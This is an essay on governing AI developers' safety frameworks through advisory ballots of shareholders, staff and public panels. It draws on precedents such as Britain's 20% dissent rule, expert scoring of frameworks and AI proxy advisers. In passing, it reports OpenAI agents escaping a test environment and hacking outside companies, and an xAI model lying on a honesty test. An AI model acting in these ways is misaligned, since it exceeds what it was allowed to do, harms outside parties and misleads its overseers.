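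The pace of development is also the subject on which ordinary polls are hardest to interpret. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. The poll figure does not show how many would still want one developer to pause if its competitors carried on, the question behind Anthropic's rewrite of its safety policy in February 2026. A deliberative panel could hear the company's argument for that change, and the case against it, before voting.

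## Votes by employees and judgments by experts

Members of a public panel have to learn about a safety framework from scratch, mostly from what the company publishes. Employees start out knowing more, because some of them wrote the framework, run its tests or build its safeguards. Some have also read evidence that outsiders cannot see. Anthropic, for example, removed an entire appendix from the public version of its February 2026 Risk Report, but it now gives the full reports to at least 200 employees. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* treats these employees as a check on the company, since they can object if the public version leaves out something important.

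Employees can also put more pressure on a developer than most shareholders can. When a shareholder sells, somebody else buys the shares and the company carries on as before, but a researcher who leaves takes years of knowledge about the company's models, perhaps to a competitor. Few people have the skills for this research, so a developer that lost a tenth of its researchers over a weak framework would struggle to replace them.

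### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

OpenAI's staff used this power in November 2023, though not over a safety framework. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying that they might leave for Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

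The directors could legally ignore the letter, but OpenAI could not have operated without nine tenths of its staff. A secret ballot with the same result would have shown how unpopular their decision was, but not how many people would resign over it. Microsoft's offer made the threat to resign believable because whole teams could move together and keep their pay. Employees who dislike a capability threshold are unlikely to get such an offer, and few would resign over the threshold.

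The numbers may also overstate support for Altman. Colleagues could see who had signed, so some people may have felt they had to sign. Many had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion and the crisis put the sale in doubt.

The letter is good evidence that staff can overturn a board's decision, but not that they would do so for the sake of safety. The directors they defeated sat on a non-profit board whose duty was to OpenAI's mission, not its investors. Staff could use the same power against a board that wanted to delay a product.

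### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of several competing developers published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The next day, Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that senior executives had signed. By 2 August the statement had 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026).

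OpenAI supported the idea in a company statement, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying that the world might at some point need to pace AI development and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Altman made a similar remark on a podcast, but this was after OpenAI had disclosed, a week before the letter, that its own AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that this incident had already forced OpenAI to pause training, so the letter may have changed little.

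The signatories had also asked for something their employers could easily support. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) points out that Anthropic and OpenAI had already endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. The signatories asked the government to act and did not threaten any consequences if the companies failed to act. No developer appears to have changed its safety framework because of the letter.

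It is also impossible to tell what most employees thought. Anthropic alone has about 5,300 staff, so even if all 1,324 signatories had worked there, they would have made up only about a quarter of its workforce. The rest may have disagreed, been afraid to sign or never seen the letter. A ballot at each company would have counted those who disagreed. It could also have included a harder question that the letter left out, whether the voters' own employer should pause if its competitors did not.

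Employees, like shareholders, may not know how many others agree with them. When the US government was pressing AI companies to accept military work on terms that Anthropic had refused, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter opposing the pressure. They wrote that the government's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. A secret ballot would also show staff how many of their colleagues agree with them, and would include people who would never sign a letter.

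### How a secret staff ballot could work

The company would give a list of its employees to an outside firm that runs elections. The firm would send each person a single-use code, preferably to a private address, so that they could vote on a device the employer does not monitor. A second firm could count the votes without seeing the names. Neither firm could then connect a person to a vote, and the company would not know who had taken part.

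Employees who have read the unredacted evidence should have their votes counted separately. Suppose that 40% of the 200 people with access to Anthropic's full Risk Report and 10% of the other 5,100 employees vote against the framework. Only 11% of all the votes are against it, which looks like strong approval. From the separate figures, outsiders could tell that something in the unpublished evidence had worried the people who saw it, without learning what it was. But if managers chose the 200 readers, they would also be choosing the best-informed voters, so it would be better to draw some of the readers at random from everyone with the necessary clearance.

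The company could publish both results and the turnout, but it should not publish results for small teams. If all six members of a team voted against the framework, publishing that team's result would reveal how each of them had voted. Omitting the result would not help if readers could calculate it by subtracting the other teams' results from the total.

Written comments are harder to publish safely, because a specific objection may reveal a trade secret or identify its author. The election firm could summarise the main objections and let the company remove confidential details, as long as the firm reported how much the company removed.

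### Why the result could mislead

Many employees own shares in the company. An engineer who has $4 million of shares and thinks a strict commitment to pause would lower the share price by 5% would expect to lose $200,000 if the company adopted it.

Suppose 1,000 employees vote and half of them approve any framework that protects the share price. The other 500 vote as they judge, and each is right 70% of the time. About 150 people will vote against the framework if it is adequate, and about 350 if it is not. The framework wins easily in both cases, so the board would learn nothing from the result alone. It would learn a lot from whether opposition was 15% or 35%, but only if it knew roughly how many employees were voting to protect their shares. Regular votes would help, because a sudden jump in opposition would be a warning even if the board did not know that number.

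Fear of retaliation could also reduce the number of votes against. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies, and asked for protection from retaliation (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). In 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and cited complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind. A secret ballot reduces this fear only if employees believe that it is secret.

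Confidentiality restricts campaigning more than voting. An employee can vote against a framework without disclosing anything, but may be unable to tell the public why. Outsiders might therefore learn that many well-informed people had objected, but not what their objections were.

The hardest bias to correct comes from who chooses to work at the company. People who think a company is reckless are less likely to apply for a job there, and employees who come to think so may leave. The company could invite people who left in the past year to vote and count their votes separately, though some would now work for competitors. The opposite bias is also possible, because a developer with a reputation for caution may attract people who are more worried about AI than the public is.

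### Existing channels for staff

Developers already let staff raise some concerns. Anthropic's board receives a quarterly summary of employee reports of suspected breaches of the company's safety policy. In March 2026 Anthropic published an update that also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports AI workers who want to report risks, notes that the procedure does not cover other misconduct.

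Such a procedure does not help an employee who thinks the policy itself is too weak. Before February 2026, an Anthropic employee could have reported the company for training a model without the safeguards it had promised. After the company dropped its unconditional promise to pause, the same conduct might no longer have been a breach.

Of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute assessed, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy by the summer of 2026. Staff surveys are even rarer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) mentions that xAI may survey employees about important future developments in AI, but such a survey would not be a vote on the company's safety framework.

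European works councils, which employees elect to represent them, come closer to an advisory vote. The Dutch Works Councils Act requires a company to ask its council for advice before certain major decisions, early enough for the advice to affect them. If the company rejects the advice, it has to give reasons and wait a month, during which the council can go to court. The judges consider whether the company could reasonably have made the decision, but do not make it themselves.

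Most of these decisions concern the business or its workforce, and the act does not mention AI safety frameworks. But it covers important environmental measures, so Dutch employees already advise on some harms to people outside the company. In Germany, a works council that has to assess the use of AI at work can call in an expert. American law has no equivalent of either system, though a developer could adopt the Dutch procedure voluntarily. A month's wait would have given Anthropic's employees time to object to the February 2026 rewrite before it took effect.

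### How outside experts score the frameworks

Outside experts have fewer reasons than employees to protect the company, and they can compare its framework with those of its competitors. Stelling and colleagues at the French non-profit SaferAI first published the most detailed comparison in December 2025. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

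The criteria fall into four groups: how a company identifies risks, how it decides which risks are acceptable, how it reduces them, and who is responsible. Each group counts for a quarter of the total, and more important criteria count for more within their group. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% if it meets the criterion to the highest standard. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may consider" doing so.

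Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best passage on each criterion from all twelve frameworks would score 54%, so developers could score much higher by adopting commitments their competitors have already made.

The scores were especially low in three areas. Nine of the twelve frameworks scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody had yet identified, and the other three scored no more than 10%. None reached 25% on stating how much risk the company would accept in terms that outsiders could check. A company could meet that criterion by stating, for example, that it would accept a chance of less than 1% per year of causing more than $500 million of damage. The median score for measures against losing control of an AI system was 6%.

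These scores measure what a company has promised, not whether its safeguards work or whether it keeps those promises. A developer could set a threshold far too high and still score well for defining it clearly. SaferAI also helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the reasons for every score, so readers can check whether any score is too generous.

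The Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers much more discretion. For its July 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, including safety frameworks, though not every expert graded every area. Those who graded safety frameworks used SaferAI's four groups of criteria but chose their own weights, and the institute published only the average of their grades. The December 2025 grades below come from the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

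| Company | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |

Both assessments put Anthropic and OpenAI at or near the top of these five companies and xAI at the bottom. They disagree about how good the best frameworks are, with the same company receiving 34% in one assessment and a B- in the other. They also assessed different documents, because Stelling and colleagues scored the version of Anthropic's policy that preceded the February 2026 rewrite.

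Anthropic's grade for its framework went up after that rewrite, although the institute criticised the company for weakening its commitment to pause and told it to reverse the change. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks at every developer. The grade covers the whole document, so improvements elsewhere, such as outside review of the Risk Reports, could outweigh a change that reviewers disliked. The grade therefore does not show whether experts approved of the change.

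### Whether scores can replace a vote

A company can learn more about what to fix from scores than from votes. Stelling and colleagues gave reasons and suggested improvements for each of their 780 scores, and a count of votes provides neither.

But the total depends on the weights the experts choose. If responsibility within the company counted for 10% of the total instead of 25%, and each of the other three groups for 30%, OpenAI would come first with about 33% and Anthropic second with about 31%. The people who bear the risk might choose different weights, and a vote would let them express their own view.

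A developer can also dismiss a low score more easily than opposition from its own staff. It can say that the reviewers do not understand its work or that they apply the standards of a different industry, but it could hardly say this of several hundred employees who had run the tests and read the unredacted reports.

There is little sign that developers rewrite their frameworks to get better scores. SaferAI published an earlier round of scores in July 2025, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). A month later, xAI issued a new version of its framework without its earlier commitment to let outside teams test its safeguards. In the next version of its own framework, Google DeepMind removed a numerical example of how much AI would have to speed up research to cross a threshold, and allowed itself to justify releasing a model by comparing its risks with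 those of competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues lowered both companies' scores on the affected criteria.

Companies have responded more readily by providing information. Five answered the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire for its December 2025 index (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). Five companies also answered in 2026, but xAI, which had taken part before, did not. Meta's framework became more detailed over the same period and its grade improved, but approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union may explain the added detail better than the grades do.

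A competitor's example may influence developers more than grades do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the company's first policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within a few months. Anthropic has an interest in claiming credit, and the other two companies may have been planning frameworks anyway. If the claim is right, though, a developer that let its staff vote on its framework might do more to persuade others to do the same than a low grade would.

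## Designing a ballot on a safety framework

Nobody appears to have published a detailed scheme for putting an AI developer's safety framework to a vote of shareholders, staff or the public. Several writers have proposed something related, but none sets out a question, an electorate and a rule for how the company must respond to the result. Anyone designing such a ballot has to combine precedents such as say on pay, Woodside's climate votes and Britain's rules on shareholder dissent, and nobody has tested the combination.

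### What people have proposed

In 2016, Sam Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI was planning to "allow wide swaths of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board". In *Sam Altman, then and now*, Marcus contrasts this remark with the safety committee OpenAI set up in May 2024, whose members included Altman. OpenAI is not known to have held such an election.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, by Nathan Schneider, Divya Siddarth and Joal Stein, suggests that AI companies refer their most contentious decisions to a council of experts and members of the public, whose decisions "may or may not be binding". This is its closest proposal to an advisory vote, and it does not mention a ballot on a safety framework. It also suggests having juries of experts score how severe a model's test results are, and giving employees committees or shares with extra votes.

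A forum post from May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, proposes a conditional pledge for researchers at the leading developers. Each researcher would sign with a real name and prove where they work. Until a set condition was met, a website would publish only the number of signatories at each company, under labels such as "Org. A". It would then reveal the names. The totals would show how many people were ready to take a risky step, but not how many of their colleagues disagreed.

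Investors have asked companies for AI policies more often than for votes on those policies. In June 2026, shareholders of the Canadian technology company Shopify rejected a request from the United Church of Canada's pension plan for an AI policy (Deschamps, 2026, *Shopify shareholders shoot down proposal to create AI policy*). The board had argued that the company's contracts and terms of service already contained clear rules on AI.

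Campaigners in California tried to make law by public vote. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a proposed AI initiative for the November 2026 ballot, which first needed the signatures of 546,651 registered voters. Californians have submitted 2,152 initiatives since the process began. Only 19% got enough signatures, and voters passed 35% of those that reached the ballot. An advisory ballot is far easier to arrange, because a company can hold one whenever it likes.

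OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that society should make decisions about frontier AI risks through representative government, rather than leaving them to private companies alone. This is a fair objection to treating a company's ballot as a substitute for law. But developers already decide how much risk to accept, and they seldom ask anyone else. Stelling and colleagues looked for signs that Google DeepMind had asked the public what level of risk it would accept, and found none.

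### What to vote on, and when

A yearly vote on the whole framework is the simplest to organise, and shareholders could hold it at the annual meeting. But a voter who supports nine commitments and objects to the tenth can give only one answer for all ten. A vote on a single change is clearer, because voters compare two texts and know that rejecting the new one means keeping the old.

Third, the ballot could ask whether the company followed its framework over the past year. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes a case voters might consider. In August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and explained that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Shareholders can form an opinion about that explanation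 without understanding the test.

Voters judging a company's compliance need someone to establish the facts. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for outside reviewers who check whether a company follows its own framework, since customers, governments and the public often cannot tell. Without such a review, a vote on compliance would mostly measure how much voters like the company.

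The best combination is probably a yearly vote on compliance and a separate vote before any weakening takes effect. A change weakens a framework if it removes a commitment, raises a threshold, exempts some models, extends a deadline or replaces "will" with "may". One such change should require a vote, even if the company strengthens the framework elsewhere. Otherwise a developer could avoid a vote by describing a mixed rewrite as an overall improvement. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, for example, dropped one promise and added others. An outside reviewer should decide what counts as a weakening, because the company has an interest in the answer.

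Requiring a vote before a company weakens its framework would cause some delay, because a listed company would have to call a special meeting of shareholders or wait for the annual one. The company could plan such changes for the annual meeting, which seems a reasonable burden when they reduce protection.

### Who would read the framework

Voters would need a short pack that shows the old and new wording side by side, with the company's reasons and a reply from its critics. It should also contain an independent assessment of whether the safeguards are adequate. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that many frameworks do not explicitly link a model's capabilities to their potential real-world effects. The assessor should therefore explain what each threshold means in practice, for example who could make a weapon only with the model's help.

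Most shareholders would not read even this. Large investors vote on tens of thousands of proposals a year, and proxy advisers have no settled method for judging safety frameworks. An AI model could read the documents for them, and two studies from 2026 tested AI systems as proxy advisers.

In *Beyond Bias*, Lee and Souther (2026) gave Meta's Llama model the text of US shareholder proposals, the supporters' arguments and the board's reply, and asked it to recommend a vote for or against. Its recommendations matched those of the proxy adviser ISS in 71.7% of cases, and in 75% when it also had the ISS guideline for that type of proposal.

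Agreement was lowest where ISS decides case by case, as it almost certainly would with a safety framework. Lee and Souther also removed all tables and figures before giving the model the text. Safety frameworks often set out their thresholds in tables, so this result is weak evidence of how well a model would judge one.

Other results are more promising. When the model supported an environmental or social proposal, the company had more environmental and social incidents the following year. ISS's recommendations did not predict these incidents. A model might therefore detect a weakness in a framework that a busy analyst would miss.

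*The AI Proxy Advisor* (Bakker, Couvert and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained to predict how a company's share price will move in the three days around a vote if a proposal passes and if it fails. The system then recommends the outcome with the higher predicted price. In close votes, returns were about 1 percentage point higher when the outcome matched the system's recommendation. The system was also more likely than ISS or Glass Lewis to oppose environmental and social proposals.

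A shareholder who used both kinds of adviser could therefore receive opposite recommendations on the same safety framework, even if both advisers worked as intended. A rise in the share price reflects what investors expect to gain from a weaker safeguard, but not most of the harm to everyone else. Bakker and colleagues treat their system's recommendations as a benchmark, not as instructions for how to vote.

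AI advice on an AI company also raises a conflict of interest. Llama's assessment of Meta's framework would be questionable, as would Claude's of Anthropic's. Investors could compare models from several developers, but if most relied on the same few, their votes would be no more independent than if they had all followed ISS.

The *Pilot Service*, a public website based on Lee and Souther's paper, discloses its prompts and model version. This lets outsiders check its advice, but a company could use the published prompt to test drafts of its framework until the model approved one. AI may be more useful for finding every place where a new version replaces a firm promise with a loose one. Voters could check that list against the text and decide for themselves.

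### Two ballots that both end 60 to 40

Suppose two developers each ask voters to approve its safety framework, and both win 60% to 40%. Both also ask those who voted no for their reasons.

| Answer | Ballot A | Ballot B |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 60% | 60% |
| Reject because the framework is too weak | 31% | 9% |
| Reject because the framework is too strict | 9% | 31% |

If voters could only choose yes or no, the two ballots would have identical published results, even though more than three quarters of the opponents in ballot A want the opposite of what their counterparts in ballot B want. A board that responded to ballot B by adding safeguards would satisfy 9% of the voters and further annoy 31%. Either board could also claim that its critics wanted what it already planned to do.

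People who vote yes should answer the second question too. Some may approve a framework they consider too weak because they prefer it to having none. If 20 of the 60 percentage points of approval in ballot A came from such voters, 51% of all voters would consider the framework too weak, even though it won comfortably.

Without those extra voters, ballot A would not be a mandate to tighten the framework. Only 31% of voters called the framework too weak, and a stricter version might lose more supporters than it gained. The board would still have reason to ask which safeguards the 31% consider too weak.

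Much of the ambiguity comes from asking people to reject a text without telling them what would replace it. If a developer proposes to weaken a commitment and "no" means keeping the old one, someone who thinks even the new version is too strict will vote yes. Nearly all the no votes will then come from people who want more protection. The second question remains useful, because the yes votes will come both from people who are content with the new version and from people who want to weaken the commitment further.

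The ballot should also let voters judge a framework's clarity and adequacy separately. Vanguard supported climate plans if companies explained them well, and a fund that treats safety frameworks this way should be able to say that a framework is clear without endorsing its safeguards. Asset managers already give reasons for some of their votes. In a Morningstar study of 15 AI proposals, reported by the pensions magazine IPE, managers who voted against often said they were satisfied with the information they had.

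American proxy cards normally let shareholders choose only for, against or abstain, which makes it slightly awkward to ask whether a framework's safeguards should be stronger or less strict. The one exception is the vote on whether to hold executive pay votes every one, two or three years. A company could get around the restriction by adding two resolutions, one for stronger safeguards and one for less strict ones.

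### When dissent requires a response

Britain's Corporate Governance Code is a useful model for deciding when a company must respond to a vote. If at least 20% of votes go against the board's recommendation on any resolution, the company should explain, when it announces the result, how it will consult shareholders to find out why they objected. It should publish an update within six months, and then describe in its next annual report how shareholders' views affected the board's decisions. Listed companies must follow the code or explain why they have not.

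From 2017, a trade body for fund managers also kept a public register of these votes, with links to the companies' responses. According to IPE, the government wanted to draw attention to large minorities that opposed executive pay, since shareholders rarely rejected it outright. The Investment Association's *Over one fifth of FTSE companies listed on public register* reports that more than a fifth of the companies in the main British share index appeared on the register in its first year, and that pay accounted for 38% of the resolutions listed. Markets Media's *Shareholder Dissent Hits Quarter Of FTSE All Share* puts the 2019 figure at 158 companies, or a quarter of the index. Each company puts many resolutions to its annual meeting, so the share of resolutions that draw 20% opposition is much smaller than the share of companies on the register.

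The register no longer exists, but the duty in the code remains. The Treasury announced in October 2025 that the government had asked for the register's closure, according to Simmons & Simmons' *UK Corporate Governance Update Winter 2025/26*. The Investment Association, a trade body, said in its *Comment on the discontinuation of the Public Register* (2025) that the register had achieved its purpose and that companies would continue to report under the code. The Financial Reporting Council, which writes the code, monitors compliance by assessing a random sample of 100 companies, according to its *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* page.

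Several American AI resolutions have exceeded the 20% mark. A request for a report on AI at Netflix won 43.3% of the vote, according to Board Agenda's *US shareholder proposals highlight AI fears* (2024), and a similar one at Apple won well over 20%. Both boards had recommended a vote against, so in Britain they would have had to find out why so many shareholders disagreed.

The rule would work badly at a company with a controlling holder if it counted every share. At Anthropic, for example, 20% of the total is about 40% of the outside vote. A developer should therefore apply the threshold to outside shareholders alone. It should also count shareholders, staff and a public panel separately, because a combined result would depend on how much weight the company chose to give each group.

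A promise merely to consider the result would be nearly worthless, because a board that wanted to consider it could do so anyway. When Facebook overruled its users in 2012, nobody could tell from its explanation what would have changed its mind. A developer could instead promise the following in advance:

- If less than 20% of a group votes against, it publishes the result.
- If at least 20% votes against, it also publishes a written reply before the change takes effect. The reply addresses each main objection and gives the evidence that would change the board's mind. An update follows within six months.
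- If a majority votes against, the board also hears from members of that group, waits 90 days and votes again.

The board could still adopt the change in every case. The independent assessor would publish a short opinion on whether the reply had addressed the objections, so the company would not be the final judge of its own reply.

### A complete ballot

Suppose the founders of a listed developer hold 50.1% of the votes. The company has committed in its safety framework to stop training a model if the necessary safeguards are not ready. It wants to weaken this commitment so that it would stop only if no competitor was close behind. It also wants to add an outside review of every risk report.

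The company publishes the new text in April, two months before its annual meeting, and the independent assessor reports in May. The company then asks its outside shareholders, its staff and a randomly selected panel of 600 members of the public three questions:

1. Should the company replace its present commitment to pause with the proposed one? (Yes / No, keep the present commitment / No opinion)
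2. Is the proposed commitment too weak, about right or too strict?
3. Should the company add an outside review of every risk report? (Yes / No / No opinion)

More than 85% of every group supports the outside review, so the company can adopt it immediately. The groups disagree about the commitment to pause. The percentages below leave out people who gave no opinion.

| Group | Against the change | Too weak | About right | Too strict | Required response |
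|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside shareholders | 24% | 26% | 45% | 29% | Written reply and six-month update |
| Staff who have read the full evidence | 52% | 56% | 34% | 10% | Reply, hearing, 90-day wait and second board vote |
| Other staff | 30% | 36% | 50% | 14% | Written reply and six-month update |
| Public panel | 62% | 66% | 27% | 7% | Reply, hearing, 90-day wait and second board vote |

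If the founders voted in favour, the official total would show only 12% of shareholders' votes against the change, too few to require a reply. Among outside shareholders, who are counted separately, the figure is 24%. The answers to the second question also show that more of them want a looser commitment than a stricter one. The board has to explain to the 24% why it wants to weaken the commitment, and it should also tell the 29% who want a looser one why it does not intend to go further.

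A combined staff result would likewise hide that most of the employees who have read the full evidence voted against the change. Their objection may rest on material that the company cannot publish, so the assessor should examine that material again during the 90 days and report whether it supports the change.

The panel's margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so a 62% vote against is unlikely to be due to chance in how members were selected. The members have also heard and rejected the company's argument about competitors. The board can still go ahead in the autumn, replying that pausing alone would hand the lead to a less careful developer, but it would have to do so openly, with its shareholders' support and against the public panel's advice.

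### Revisions, secrets and emergencies

Executive pay and climate plans rarely change between annual meetings, but developers revise their frameworks much more often. A series of small changes could add up to a large one that nobody had voted on. If a company raised a numerical threshold by 10% in each of five revisions, the final threshold would be 61% higher than the original. Voters should therefore always compare the new text with the last version they approved. The company should also stop citing an approval once it has changed the commitments that people voted on.

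Some evidence is too dangerous to show voters. A detailed account of how a model helped testers design a pathogen might also help an attacker. Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, suggests that companies can consult outsiders without exposing secrets by asking about a range of hypothetical situations before any of them is possible. For example, a developer might ask a panel whether it should release a model that gives amateurs some help with biological weapons if a competitor has already released an equally capable one.

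Such answers would be only a rough guide, because people may feel differently when the danger is real. The company could also claim that the real situation differed from every example. An assessor with access to the evidence should decide which hypothetical case comes closest and publish that decision, even if the evidence remains confidential.

Emergencies are easier to handle if the rules treat adding protection differently from removing it. A developer that discovers its agents attacking outside computers should be able to stop them, restrict access or tighten its framework without waiting for a vote.

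Occasionally the urgent step is to relax a rule. A government might want a new model to find flaws in hospital software during a cyberattack, before the company has finished the tests that its framework requires. The company could allow itself a 30-day exemption if it told the assessor within a day and published the reasons when it was safe to do so. Renewing the exemption should require a vote, because otherwise a temporary measure could become permanent.

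### The temptation to write a vaguer framework

A vote could make frameworks worse by rewarding vague language. Suppose 45% of voters want a firm commitment to pause, 35% want no commitment and 20% would accept either. A firm commitment would win 65% of the vote, and a text that rules out pausing would win 55%. But a promise to "consider pausing where appropriate" might win almost everyone's vote, because each side can assume the company agrees with it.

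Developers already have reasons to write vaguely. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it classified the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics said the company's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting against its developers' intentions. Gallagher reports that OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said these safeguards were meant only for models that could also work independently for long periods. xAI's 50% limit on lying embarrassed the company more because outsiders could compare it with a score.

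The law can add to this temptation. Gallagher describes Anthropic's compliance document for California as much thinner than its voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. A developer could win a vote on an ambitious voluntary policy while keeping its legal duties minimal. The ballot should therefore cover both documents and show voters which promises are legally binding.

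Two rules would discourage vague commitments. Replacing a measurable commitment with a discretionary one should count as a weakening and require a separate vote. The assessor should also list on the ballot paper which commitments outsiders can check and which depend on the company's judgement.

Greater precision has a drawback, however. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design Anthropic's original policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force a damaging slowdown. He did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. But a developer that also feared losing a vote on its compliance would be under even more pressure to find that its models were safe.

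Some vagueness is also unavoidable, since nobody can yet define every dangerous capability in a way that will still make sense in two years. Voters should tolerate more vagueness in those definitions than in the company's procedures. A developer can promise to give 60 days' notice of a change, let an outside reviewer see the full evidence and publish the reviewer's conclusion, whatever its next model can do. Voters can check whether it kept those promises without judging the model themselves.
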